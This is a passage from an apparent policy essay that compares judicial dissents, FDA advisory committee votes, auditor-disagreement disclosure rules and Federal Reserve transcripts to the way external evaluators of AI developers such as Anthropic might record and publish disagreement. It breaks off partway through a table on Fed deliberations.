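Federal appeals judges sometimes join a majority they think is wrong, even though they have life tenure. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) calls this "dissent aversion." Writing a dissent takes time, and it also makes work for the majority, whose members may resent it and be less accommodating in later cases.

They illustrate the effect with a hypothetical court of twelve judges, five appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic ones, who sit in panels of three. A judge outnumbered by two appointees of the other party disagrees with them 40% of the time but dissents in only a quarter of those disagreements. About 8% of the court's cases would then have a dissent, compared with about 32% if the judges dissented whenever they disagreed.

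The actual rate was also just under 8% in a random sample of 1,025 published appeals decisions from 1989 to 1991. Judges who disagreed less and dissented more readily could produce the same rate, so this doesn't prove that appeals judges suppress three disagreements out of four. The Supreme Court provides better evidence. Its justices dissented in 62% of cases, and having nine judges instead of three should only roughly double the rate. Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap to weaker dissent aversion on the Supreme Court, where each justice writes only eight to ten majority opinions a year, compared with an average of 54 for an appeals judge. But the Supreme Court also chooses unusually hard cases, so its members probably disagree more often.

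Judges seem to dissent a good deal less when their workload is heavier. Across the twelve regional appeals courts between 1990 and 2006, a 10% increase in cases per judge went with a fall of about 7% in the dissent rate. After the government divided one large appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, in the early 1980s, its average dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7%. The heavier caseload explained this fall better than the smaller number of judges did. Epstein and colleagues had expected a smaller court to dissent less because its judges sit together more often and have more reason to stay on good terms.

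An outside evaluator with ten business days to assess a model has a similar reason to drop an objection, even if the developer applies no pressure. Anthropic requires full external reviewers to say whether they disagree with any key claim, which should help because they do not have to volunteer a dissent.

### How much influence dissents have

Epstein and colleagues measured influence by how often later majority opinions cited a dissent. They compared dissents with the majority opinions in the same cases:

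| Cases | Citing court | Average citations of the majority opinion | Average citations of the dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 206 Supreme Court cases with one dissent | Supreme Court | 7.8 | 0.24 |
| 206 Supreme Court cases with one dissent | Appeals courts | 145 | 1.5 |
| 80 appeals cases with a dissent | Same appeals court | 13.2 | 0.14 |
| 80 appeals cases with a dissent | Other appeals courts | 5.3 | 0.14 |

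Of the 80 dissents in appeals cases, 72 were never cited by the same court. The typical dissent therefore had almost no visible influence on later law, and *Dred Scott* is a very unusual example.

But citations understate the value of being allowed to dissent. A judge who can show that the majority has misread a precedent can threaten to embarrass it publicly, so the majority will often compromise before the dissent appears. Epstein and colleagues infer that published dissents tend to be the weaker ones, or to concern values on which neither side can prove the other wrong. The same may happen in AI reviews when a developer revises its report to meet an objection, as Anthropic did for METR.

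A dissent may also get a case a second hearing. Epstein and colleagues examined 650 requests for Supreme Court review that the Court granted between 1986 and 1993 and a random sample of 705 that it denied. They estimated that the Court granted 1.7% of requests when no appeals judge had dissented and 9.0% when one had. They did not control for other differences between the cases, and hard cases are more likely both to divide judges and to interest the Supreme Court. Still, a busy court can use dissents to see quickly where to look, and a board or regulator with many safety reports to read could use reviewers' dissents in the same way.

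Dissents also made more work for the majority. In appeals cases, a dissent added about 1,380 words to the majority opinion, after allowing for factors such as caseload and whether the court reversed an earlier decision. Majority opinions without a dissent averaged about 3,350 words. Epstein and colleagues count the extra words as a burden, but Ginsburg would presumably count many of them as an improvement because they answer objections.

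### The EU court's case for secrecy

Judges of the EU Court of Justice serve six-year terms, which governments can renew. If votes were public, a judge who ruled against their own government could lose the job for it. The court's defenders argue that secret votes and a single judgment protect judges from this pressure. Some of its judges add that unanimity strengthens the court's authority and that having to agree on a text makes them deliberate more seriously.

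The founders of the court considered allowing dissents but instead created the post of Advocate General, an officer who publishes an independent, non-binding opinion before the judges deliberate on a case. Maurice Lagrange, who drafted the court's original statute, called the post "a sort of compensation" for the ban on dissents. The public can compare the Advocate General's reasoning with the judgment without learning how any judge voted. An external evaluator could similarly publish an opinion before an AI developer decides whether to release a model, although none of METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports came early enough to do this.

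Because the court publishes only a single judgment, lawyers cannot tell a narrow decision from a unanimous one, or learn what argument nearly won. The court itself indicated in 1995 that another arrangement could protect its judges, when it told the EU's member governments that it would not object to longer, non-renewable terms.

### The judicial trilemma

Jeffrey Dunoff and Mark Pollack generalise the EU court's problem into what they call the judicial trilemma. They argue that an international court can maximise at most two of three things people want from it: independence, accountability and transparency. Independence is the judges' freedom to decide on the facts and the law. Accountability means checks on judges' power, mainly the need to win reappointment. Transparency means that outsiders can identify each judge's position. *Introduction to Symposium on Jeffrey L. Dunoff and Mark A.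 Pollack* (de Búrca, 2017) introduces a set of replies to their article.

If governments can see how judges vote and can refuse to reappoint them, judges have a reason to vote as their governments would like, which puts judicial independence at risk. A court can remove this reason by hiding the votes or by ending reappointment.

| Court | Term of office | Individual positions | Value it gives up or puts at risk |
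|---|---|---|---|
| EU Court of Justice | Six years, renewable | Secret | Transparency |
| European Court of Human Rights | Nine years, not renewable | Published and signed | Accountability |
| German Constitutional Court | Twelve years, not renewable | Published and signed | Accountability |
| International Court of Justice | Nine years, renewable | Published and signed | Independence |

Germany fits the pattern well, though Dunoff and Pollack wrote about international courts. The 1970 reform that permitted dissents also ended the reappointment of constitutional judges.

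The Strasbourg court illustrates the danger of combining public votes with reappointment. In 1997, its Bulgarian judge joined a unanimous ruling against Bulgaria, and the next year his government did not renominate him. The timing doesn't prove that his vote was the reason, and Dunoff and Pollack do not claim that judges necessarily give in to this kind of pressure. Member states later replaced renewable terms with a single nine-year term. All seven sitting Strasbourg judges whom Dunoff and Pollack interviewed supported the change.

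Secrecy does not always protect judges, because a government that dislikes a collective decision can punish anyone who helped make it. Members of the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which heard trade disputes, served renewable terms, and their individual opinions were anonymous. In 2016, the United States still blocked the reappointment of the body's South Korean member, citing decisions in which he had taken part.

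*Judicial Trilemma Visits Latin American Judicial Politics* (Guim, 2017) points out that life tenure can also give a government more reason to remove a hostile judge. The government may tolerate one who will leave soon, but might think it worth the political damage to remove one who would otherwise stay for decades. According to de Búrca, another critic, Gleider Hernández, would add the court's collective authority as a fourth value. Judges might then have reason to issue a single opinion even if nobody could threaten their jobs.

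### Reviewers who need to be invited back

An external evaluator who hopes for another contract or continued access is in much the same position as a judge with a renewable term. METR acknowledged this when it discussed criticising Anthropic's redactions.

The EU court's solution, secret votes, would reduce transparency and give such an evaluator very little independence. Secrecy protects EU judges because the governments that reappoint them can't see their votes. A confidential review hides a dissent from the public, but the developer who decides whether to invite the evaluator back can read the whole review.

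Secrecy might still help somewhat, because a private dissent embarrasses the developer less and gives it less reason to retaliate. But if a developer drops an evaluator soon after a published dissent, outsiders can notice and ask why. Apollo Research kept working with Anthropic after its advice on Claude Opus 4 was published, but that is one case, and Anthropic had not released the version Apollo objected to.

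The Strasbourg and German solution looks more promising for AI. A developer could hire a reviewer for a non-renewable fixed term, or someone else, such as a regulator, could choose the reviewer. Reviewers would then lose accountability to the developer, but this is worth much less than a court's accountability to governments because the developer is the party under review. Reviewers would still need some check on careless work, which publishing their methods and evidence would provide. Following Guim's argument, reviewers with long appointments would also need protection against early dismissal.

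So the trilemma holds for reviewers in a weaker form. Evaluators risk their independence when they publish under their own names and depend on the developer for their next invitation. Secrecy, the usual remedy, works badly for them, but ending reappointment has less of its usual drawback. A shortage of qualified evaluators may be a bigger obstacle to single terms, since a developer that could use each group only once might soon run out.

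Anonymity is more useful inside an evaluator's team. METR could publish the minority's estimate and reasons without naming the dissenters, as the WTO's Appellate Body did with separate opinions. This would protect dissenters who might later want a job at the developer, and readers would still learn what the disagreement was about.

### Does disagreement reduce public acceptance?

Many judges have worried that visible division weakens a court. Chief Justice John Roberts suggested in 2006 that the Supreme Court should aim for more unanimity and fewer separate opinions, partly out of concern for its legitimacy, as Sunstein (2024) recounts. Ginsburg agreed that unanimity had added weight to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools. A developer might similarly worry that a published dissent would make the public reject a sound decision.

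The evidence is mixed on whether the size of the Court's majority affects public attitudes. Salamone (2014), in *Judicial Consensus and Public Opinion*, notes that several studies between 1981 and 2005 found no effect. Zink, Spriggs and Scott challenged this in 2009, with results suggesting that unanimity increases agreement with the Court's decisions across a range of issues.

Salamone used survey experiments to find out when the size of the majority matters. *Public Perceptions of Judicial Unanimity and Dissent* (Salamone, 2011) gives the more detailed account and describes a nationally representative sample. Respondents considered Supreme Court decisions on same-sex unions, employee privacy and contract disputes. Some learned that the vote was unanimous, others that it was eight to one or five to four, and a baseline group served as a comparison. Salamone then compared how many people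 in each group agreed with the decision and how many accepted it, separating those who had already supported the outcome from those who had opposed it.

The effect depended on how much people already cared about the issue. On highly charged issues, the size of the majority made no difference. On issues of moderate importance to the public, people inclined to oppose the ruling were more receptive to it when the Court was divided. Salamone attributes this to procedural justice, in that the losing side sees a dissent as a sign that the Court took its arguments seriously. On low-profile issues, a large majority could move opinion towards the ruling.

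These results give a developer little reason to expect that publishing a dissent will reduce acceptance of a release. A dissent might reassure some opponents that someone had made their case. But Salamone found no similar effect in experiments on lower courts, so the effect may depend on the Supreme Court's unusual standing, whereas few people have heard of any AI evaluator. *No Shelter in Unanimity* (2026) uses three experiments to examine whether unanimous rulings promote legitimacy and, as its title suggests, emphasises the limits of unanimity.

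Salamone found that dissent on the Supreme Court attracts newspaper attention even after accounting for other features that make a case newsworthy. Narrower majorities also received more critical coverage. Zilis argues in *The Limits of Legitimacy* that reporters emphasise dissents to dramatise complicated cases, which encourages controversy over particular rulings. A developer that publishes a dissent should expect headlines about it, even if the reviewer's objection is narrow.

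Public acceptance is also a doubtful goal for a safety review. A court needs people to obey rulings they dislike, but a developer does not need the public to trust a model regardless of the evidence. A well-founded dissent that makes people trust a release less has probably improved their judgement.

### Publishing reasons without publishing deliberations

Even courts that publish dissents keep their deliberations private. The statute of the International Court of Justice requires deliberations to "take place in private and remain secret", and the Strasbourg court has a similar rule. Judges at both courts read these rules as allowing them to publish votes and signed opinions. The EU court also has a secrecy rule, but its judges have treated even the number of votes as part of the deliberations.

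A signed dissent contains the reasons a judge is willing to defend after hearing the other side. It leaves out the tentative arguments, the bargaining over wording and the positions the judge abandoned. Supreme Court justices abandon positions fairly often. In a study of the 1969 to 1985 terms cited by Epstein and colleagues, at least one justice switched sides between the first private vote and the published decision in 36.6% of cases. Most justices who switched joined the majority. Justice Byron White, for example, moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases where he had first voted with the minority.

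A justice who knew that their first vote would be public might hesitate to cast it honestly or to change it later. The chilling effect is therefore a stronger objection to publishing discussions than to publishing final reasons. It is strongest against publishing verbatim transcripts of deliberation, as the Federal Reserve does after a delay.

Like courts, AI developers could publish a reviewer's final opinion and reasons but keep private the early comments, employee interviews and arguments within the review team. METR already goes further than courts when it publishes an original review alongside an updated one, because the original contains objections that METR later dropped. Ginsburg, by contrast, never published the first draft that Scalia's dissent helped her improve. But METR's original review is a finished opinion on the first version of a report, so publishing it does not expose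 the discussions behind it.

### What judges have and reviewers lack

Courts also differ from AI reviews in that judges and their readers usually share a public record. Anyone could check Curtis's claim about the five states, and a later court can reread the evidence and decide that the dissent was right. A reviewer's dissent may depend on internal data that the developer has redacted. Scientists who read it years later might then know that the reviewer objected but be unable to tell whether the objection was sound. If reviewers' dissents are to influence later decisions as the best judicial dissents have, someone has to preserve the evidence and eventually let others see it.

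Judges also vote on the outcome. On a panel of three, a judge needs to persuade only one colleague to win, and a judge in the majority may soften an opinion to keep a colleague's vote. An external evaluator has no vote, so their influence depends mostly on the developer expecting others to see the objection. A confidentiality agreement therefore reduces an evaluator's influence more than it would reduce a judge's.

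## FDA advisory committees and market-sensitive disagreement

Outside experts advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on new medicines. They vote, as judges do, but the agency can approve a drug that most of them opposed. This makes them similar to external evaluators at an AI company, except that they disagree in public, before the decision, and sometimes with billions of dollars in share value at stake.

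### How a committee works in public

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, open them to the public and keep records the public can inspect. When FDA wants advice on a drug, its staff and the company prepare briefing documents on the evidence. FDA removes confidential material and posts the documents about two business days before the meeting. FDA's *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents* lists separate guidance on releasing these materials, on members' financial interests and on the hearing where the public can speak.

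At the meeting, the company and FDA's reviewers present their cases and answer questions. The committee then discusses the evidence and usually votes, and FDA later posts a transcript.

The Act lets an agency close part of a meeting to protect trade secrets. For example, a company could explain its manufacturing process in a closed session and then defend its clinical results in the open session. This exception is much narrower than Anthropic's right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report.

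FDA (2008) set out how committees should vote. Before the vote, the chair should ask for the views of every member, including non-voting members. The question should have few qualifiers and not be leading. Afterwards, someone reads out each member's name and vote, and members may explain any important qualifications. A member who votes yes for unusual reasons can therefore record a concurrence, and one who found the data insufficient can say so.

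The FDA considered secret ballots generally inappropriate because the public should be able to know which expert holds each opinion. It instead tried to protect committee members' independence by changing when they vote.

### Why members vote at the same time

Committee members used to vote in turn. FDA proposed simultaneous voting in 2007, after recommendations from the Institute of Medicine and pressure from Congress, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA advisory committee changes* (2007). The final guidance, issued in August 2008, allows a show of hands, yes and no cards, or written ballots.

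FDA's main worry was momentum, in which the first few votes influence the later ones, perhaps without the later voters noticing. It thought a passionate audience could make this worse. A remark during the voting could also change how the remaining members understood the question, so that they answered a different question from those who had already voted.

An example with invented numbers shows how much momentum could matter. Suppose eleven members each judge a drug correctly 70% of the time, independently. If they vote simultaneously, the majority will be wrong about 8% of the time. Now suppose they vote in turn, and anyone who sees one side ahead by two or more votes assumes the others know better and joins them. The majority will then be wrong about 16% of the time, because two early mistakes can lead everyone else to vote the same way. FDA might also see an 11 to 0 vote and not know that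 several members had doubts.

Real committee members hear each other's views during the discussion, so simultaneous voting removes only some of their influence on one another. A developer that consults several AI evaluators could go further by collecting all of their written verdicts before sharing any of them.

FDA's voting procedure is only a recommendation. The Federation of American Scientists (2024) proposed that the agency eliminate sequential voting and require a vote at every meeting that reviews a medical product. *FDA officials argue for retaining advisory committee votes* (Eglovitch, 2024) reports that agency officials also defended the votes that year, arguing that they clarify a committee's deliberations.

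### Aducanumab: a dissent in the appendix

Aducanumab is an antibody that removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its developer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in March 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. Biogen later concluded that patients on a high dose in one trial, EMERGE, had benefited. The other trial, ENGAGE, remained negative.

FDA staff worked closely with Biogen on the data. A record released by House Oversight Committee Democrats shows that Tristan Massie, an FDA statistical reviewer, attended a joint meeting on July 2, 2019. He still went on to reject the company's case.

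On November 4, 2020, two days before the committee met, FDA posted a briefing document it had prepared with Biogen. The agency's clinical reviewers argued that ENGAGE did not undermine EMERGE. They said that patients in ENGAGE had received less of the high dose and that its high-dose group happened to include more people whose disease was advancing quickly. Massie's review appeared in the same document, and the statistical reviewers called for a new trial, according to Pink Sheet's *Biogen's Aducanumab*.

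FDA had therefore published a dissent by one of its own employees, with full reasons, seven months before its decision. But the joint format with Biogen made the disagreement harder to follow. Oakes (2020), in *Adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*, reported that some committee members had trouble separating FDA's views from Biogen's. The consumer group Public Citizen (2020) called the joint document "unprecedented" and complained that the close collaboration had compromised the agency's independence. Alzforum's *Aducanumab Still Needs to Prove Itself, Researchers Say* describes the clinical review as glowing and the statistical one as critical, and reports that the conflict dismayed the committee and the scientists listening.

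The committee had eleven voting members. BioSpace (2020) carried Biogen's statement of the first two votes, and Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab* gives the other two:

| Question | Yes | No | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does EMERGE, viewed without regard to ENGAGE, provide strong evidence that the drug works? | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Does PRIME, a small earlier study, provide supporting evidence? | 0 | 7 | 4 |
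| Is there strong evidence of an effect on the biology of the disease? | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Given all the evidence, is it reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug works? | 0 | 10 | 1 |

In its first question, FDA asked committee members to set aside the trial that had failed. This is hard to reconcile with FDA's own advice to avoid qualifiers and leading questions. Members criticised the framing, arguing that with one positive and one negative trial, the positive result was as likely to be the anomaly as the negative one, according to Alzforum's *FDA Advisory Committee Throws Cold Water on Aducanumab Filing*.

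FDA's *Draft Questions* (2020) also let members answer "uncertain", so the record distinguishes those who thought the evidence was inadequate from those who could not decide. On PRIME, four of the eleven chose "uncertain". A yes-or-no vote would have forced them to take a side or abstain.

### What happened to Biogen's shares

Each public step moved Biogen's share price, or led Nasdaq to stop trading:

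| Date | Event | Biogen shares |
|---|---|---|
| November 4, 2020 | FDA posts the briefing document | Up about 44% |
| November 6, 2020 | Committee meets and votes | Trading halted |
| November 9, 2020 | First trading day after the vote | Down about 28% |
| June 7, 2021 | FDA approves the drug | Up about 38% |

Massie's dissent was public on the day Biogen's shares rose 44%. Investors evidently gave more weight to the clinical reviewers' favourable view, although Osborne (2020) reported in *Biogen’s aducanumab adcom to mull statistical significance* that analysts' opinions of aducanumab's chances were "decidedly mixed". The committee's vote then wiped out most or all of the gain.

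Investors were trying to predict FDA's decision, not judge whether the drug worked. Drug Discovery and Development describes a panel of three former FDA employees that the bank UBS convened. After reading the briefing document, two of them put the chance of approval at 70%, or 90% if the committee voted in favour. If they thought a favourable vote was as likely as not, their estimates imply about a 50% chance of approval after an unfavourable vote, since 70 is the average of 90 and 50. They would then have considered the vote important but far from decisive.

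The FDA made the disagreement public even though it could move the market. It announced the meeting in advance and released its documents to everyone. Nasdaq halted trading, so nobody could profit by hearing the discussion a few minutes before other investors. The price still fell sharply when trading resumed, but by then investors had had a weekend to read about the vote.

A fall like this costs shareholders money, but it isn't necessarily a harm that regulators should prevent. If the committee was right, people who bought shares on November 5 paid too much, and keeping the vote secret would have let others make the same mistake. The stronger objection to publishing is that some dissents are wrong, and an investor who sells because of one may lose money permanently. Publishing the reasons along with the verdict reduces this risk, since other experts can challenge a mistaken dissent before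 it has a lasting effect.

Biogen is also an unusually clear case because much of its expected growth depended on one drug. A dissent about one of a large AI developer's several models might move the developer's shares much less.

### Approval on different grounds

Three committee members, Caleb Alexander, Scott Emerson and Aaron Kesselheim, continued to object while the FDA was deciding. They wrote in the medical journal *JAMA* in March 2021 that there was "no persuasive evidence" to support approval, as Alzforum's *Advisory Committee Again Urges FDA to Vote No on Aducanumab* reports. An AI evaluator who signed a typical confidentiality agreement might not have been free to publish such an objection.

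FDA approved the drug on June 7 through its accelerated pathway, reasoning that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to benefit patients, and required Biogen to run another trial. The committee had considered whether the drug affected the biology of the disease but had not voted on whether this made a benefit likely, so FDA overruled its advisers partly by changing the basis for approval.

An AI developer could also change its argument for release after a reviewer objects. Suppose a reviewer objects that a model is more capable than the developer claims, and the developer then releases it on the grounds that its safeguards are strong. The objection may be correct but no longer decisive, and nobody outside the company may have reviewed the new argument. Reviewers should therefore identify in their dissents which argument they examined, and they should have a chance to respond if the developer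 changes it.

Three committee members, Joel Perlmutter, David Knopman and Kesselheim, resigned within days of the approval. Knopman had not taken part in the November meeting. The resignations could not reverse the decision, but anyone who wanted to understand the reasons for them could read the documents and votes from November.

FDA also answered its critics. On the day of the approval, Billy Dunn, who directed FDA's work on neurology drugs and had led the agency's side of the November meeting, used *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease* (2021) to thank the committee for its "candid discussion and feedback." Later, Citeline's *FDA On What Aduhelm AdCom Got Wrong* described newly released reviews in which FDA staff tried to counter the committee's criticisms and took the unusual step of citing data from two other experimental drugs. Publishing the reply alongside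 the objections was fair to both sides, but it came too late for outsiders to influence the approval.

In 2022, Medicare limited its coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials, and Biogen announced in January 2024 that it would stop selling it. The published objections may have contributed to these decisions, but their effect cannot be separated from that of the trial results they were based on.

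### Changes at FDA in 2025

In April 2025, the FDA said it would, where the law allowed, bar employees of the companies it regulates from serving on its advisory committees. Later that year George Tidmarsh, then head of its drug centre, said he wanted to move away from asking committees to review individual drugs. That change would give outside experts fewer chances to object publicly before the FDA makes a decision.

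The FDA became more open about its own objections in 2025. In July it published more than 200 complete response letters, in which the agency tells a company why it will not approve the company's application in its present form. In September it said it would publish new letters promptly.

Companies could previously describe these letters in their own words. In a 2015 *BMJ* article, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release for 11 of the letters, and 13 press releases included none of FDA's stated reasons. The press releases mentioned about 14% of the statements in the letters. This is some of the best evidence for publishing a reviewer's own words, since it shows what investors and patients can miss when the company under review summarises the objections. AI developers can omit objections in the same way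 when they summarise an evaluator's findings in a system card.

### When a company disagrees with its auditor

A company listed on a US exchange must have an independent auditor examine its accounts. The company pays the auditor and can replace it, so the auditor has some of the same reasons as an AI evaluator to avoid disagreeing with the company. US securities rules let the company change auditors but make it hard to hide a disagreement that came before the change.

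A company that changes its auditor must report the change within four business days under Item 4.01 of Form 8-K, the form for important events between regular reports. Under Item 304 of Regulation S-K, a set of disclosure rules, the company must state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed. It must also describe any disagreement about accounting, disclosure or the scope of the audit since the start of the last two financial years, if the auditor would have mentioned the disagreement in the audit report had the company not resolved it.

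The company must disclose disagreements with its auditor, whether or not they were resolved. A difference of opinion counts as a disagreement even if nobody argued about it, unless it was an early difference based on incomplete facts that further facts settled to the auditor's satisfaction. Like court practice, the rule keeps tentative views private but requires disclosure of views people still held after hearing the other side.

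The company must also show the auditor its account and ask for a letter to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, stating whether the auditor agrees and, if not, where it differs. The company normally has to file the letter within ten business days. A misleading account is therefore risky, because the auditor is best placed to contradict it and will do so in public.

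The SEC has a similar rule for directors in Item 5.02 of Form 8-K. If a director resigns over a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices, and an executive officer knows of the disagreement, the company must describe it within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. The director can also send another letter disputing the company's description.

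Auditors have more power than these rules alone give them. An auditor who thinks the accounts are wrong can issue an adverse opinion, and one who could not get enough evidence can disclaim an opinion, the accounting equivalent of a limitation statement. The SEC generally won't accept accounts with either, so the company usually has to fix the problem. An AI developer, by contrast, can release a model despite an evaluator's dissent.

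No comparable rule covers AI safety evaluators. If one existed, a developer that dropped an evaluator would have to disclose any serious disagreement between them and publish the evaluator's response. This would give some protection to evaluators who worry about not being invited back, without requiring the developer to keep hiring them. The rule would need a different trigger, because auditors hold a continuing appointment, while an evaluator may work on one model for two weeks and not be asked back for the next release. A developer might instead have to explain at each release why an evaluator of its previous model did not take part.

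### Releasing sensitive facts to everyone at once

Before the SEC's Regulation FD ("fair disclosure") took effect in 2000, companies could give important news to favoured analysts or large investors first. Now a company that intentionally gives such people material non-public information must release it to everyone at the same time. If the disclosure was accidental, the company must publish the information promptly, generally within 24 hours. Companies may still share private data with people who have agreed to keep it confidential, such as an outside evaluator.

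Regulation FD covers companies and people acting for them, so it usually doesn't apply to an independent evaluator that publishes its own opinion. Evaluators can still usefully follow its principle of equal access by posting a dissent on a public website outside trading hours, which gives every investor a chance to read it before the market opens. The developer will already have seen a draft, so both the developer and the evaluator need to stop anyone with access to the draft from trading on it.

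Keeping a dissent confidential still leaves a risk of insider trading. If an evaluator sends the dissent to the developer's executives, its board and a regulator, several dozen people may know something that investors do not. Any of them could trade on it or tell someone else until the information becomes public or stops mattering. Market sensitivity is therefore a good reason to control when and how a developer publishes a dissent, but not to keep it secret indefinitely.

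Not every dissent will be material to investors. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its likelihood and the size of its effect. Suppose a reviewer's objection creates a 5% chance that a developer will have to withdraw a model that brings in 40% of its revenue. The expected loss is 2% of revenue, which investors might well care about. If the model brings in only 1% of revenue, the same objection hardly matters to them, though it may matter a great deal to public safety.

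Securities law cannot replace a rule about safety disclosures, and it does not require a company to reveal everything investors would like to know. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue under the main anti-fraud rule over half-truths, but not over pure silence. A developer that does not mention its reviewers may be safe from such a lawsuit, but one that tells investors outside experts support a release, without mentioning that one of them objected, takes a legal risk.

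### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing on October 26, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). It sold shares at $83 and raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). On November 19, their first day of trading, the shares opened 34% above the offer price but were only about 14% above it by mid-afternoon. Swings this large could make it difficult to tell how much a reviewer's dissent had moved the price.

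METR published its study of AI acceleration at Anthropic on November 5, ten days after the filing and two weeks before trading began. Investors could therefore read METR's main conclusions before then, but not most of the evidence behind them.

Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It includes a warning that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), thought the company had played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary business matters. In his reading, Anthropic would keep its embedded evaluators but would not slow down on its own.

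A general warning is less informative than a dissent. Investors already know that a safeguard could fail, but an evaluator who got past it in nine of sixty attempts can tell them that it does. In a 2021 case against Alphabet, Google's parent company, a federal appeals court held that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical when it has already materialised. If Anthropic learned from a reviewer that an important safeguard had failed, its general warning might not protect it from liability.

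As a listed company, Anthropic must now follow the rules on auditors and directors. If a director resigned over a decision to release a model and an executive knew the reason, Anthropic would have to disclose the disagreement publicly within four business days. The rule would not apply if the head of a safety team, or a trustee of the Long-Term Benefit Trust who was not a director, resigned for the same reason. These people may know more about the model than most directors, but Anthropic would not have to tell investors why they left unless another rule required it.

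OpenAI has not listed its shares. It submitted a confidential draft of its filing in June 2026 without deciding when to list, Wehner reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (2026). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a 2026 listing, citing unfinished safety work. On November 18 he repeated that OpenAI planned to go public eventually but gave no date, the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网 reported in *Anthropic上市前夕 奥特曼重申OpenAI上市计划 此前曾因安全考量暂缓* (2026). Until OpenAI lists or otherwise comes under the SEC's reporting rules, it does not have to file a Form 8-K if a director resigns over a safety dispute.

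A listing also gives internal reviewers a more direct financial interest in what they write. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to hold no equity in the company, but employees who review its models may own shares that would lose value if the public read their objections. They may also know about an unpublished dissent when they want to sell. The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO* describes a possible safeguard that Anthropic was considering before the listing, in which employees would sell on schedules fixed in advance. Such schedules make it harder to trade on a particular dissent, but employees would still have a reason to want a high share price when their sales are due.

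## Evidence on candour from the Federal Reserve and scientific journals

Employees who own shares in an AI developer have a reason to soften an objection even if nobody outside the company will read it. Publication adds a separate pressure to hold back, which is hard to test because withheld objections usually leave no record. But the US Federal Reserve accidentally created good conditions for a test in 1993, and scientific journals have run experiments on their own reviewers.

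### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors based in Washington and the presidents of the 12 regional Reserve Banks, and 12 of the 19 vote at any one time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993, when the Fed was under pressure from Congress, most members learned that staff had transcribed the tapes and kept the transcripts. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts with a five-year delay, and then extended the policy to future meetings.

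Economists can therefore compare what the same members said when they thought their discussions were private with what they said when they expected publication. The switch to publication surprised most of the committee and was not a response to how its debates were going, so it works as a natural experiment.

The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had argued against publication. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) quotes his warning to a House committee that the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements" if members had to worry about their half-formed ideas becoming public. He also predicted that members would settle matters privately before the meeting.

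### Fewer objections after 1993

*The FOMC* (Meade, 2005) used meeting transcripts to record how members voted on Greenspan's proposals and whether they spoke against them. The committee nearly always adopted his proposals unchanged, and only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members often objected aloud and then voted in favour. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas, 2025) attributes this partly to the chair's unusual power. Meade also points to a similar gap at the US Supreme Court in the late 1800s, where the dissent rate was 40% in the justices' private votes and 9% in official decisions.

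In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) found that the prospect of publication had made committee members less willing to dissent. In an earlier version (2004), they reported this effect for opinions on both the current interest rate and which way the committee should lean next.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, used Meade's data to compare 32 meetings before the change with 32 after it. They left out 1993 and counted only voting members. The figures for regional presidents follow by subtraction:

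| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced dissents | 48 | 27 | −44% |
| by governors | 17 | 5 | −71% |
| by regional presidents | 31 | 22 | −29% |
| Voiced dissent, then voted with the chairman | 27 | 16 | −41% |
| Official dissenting votes | 35 | 13 | −63% |

Members voiced dissent in about 15% of their recorded opinions before the change and about 8% after it. Probably not all of this fall was due to the transcripts. The Fed already published members' votes before 1993, yet dissenting votes fell even more steeply than voiced dissents. Publishing the discussion could have discouraged dissenting votes indirectly, since a member who had not argued against a proposal would have trouble explaining a vote against it. But other changes may also have contributed, such as the Clinton administration's appointment of several academic economists to the Board in these years.

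Swank and colleagues considered whether members simply had less to disagree about after 1993. They concluded that monetary policy had probably become more complicated, which makes this explanation less likely.

### Better preparation and less debate

Hansen and colleagues used a computer to analyse the wording of all 149 regular meetings under Greenspan. Their program grouped words that tended to occur together into 40 topics and estimated how much each speaker said about each topic. Their main comparison covered the 19 members serving when the transcripts came to light, in meetings from about four years before and after.

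They also divided each meeting into two parts. In the review of the economy, members present information they have spent weeks gathering. In the policy debate, they react to the chairman's proposal and to each other, so they have more opportunity to conform.

Members' behaviour could have changed between the two periods because of the economy rather than publication, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Outsiders know less about newcomers' ability, so newcomers' reputations depend more on what the transcripts show. If publication affects members through their reputations, newcomers should change their behaviour more than veterans.

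The table shows the average change and the additional change for a member with 20 years' less experience at the Fed, both as a percentage of the average before publication:

| Measure | Average change | Additional change for newcomers |
|---|---|---|
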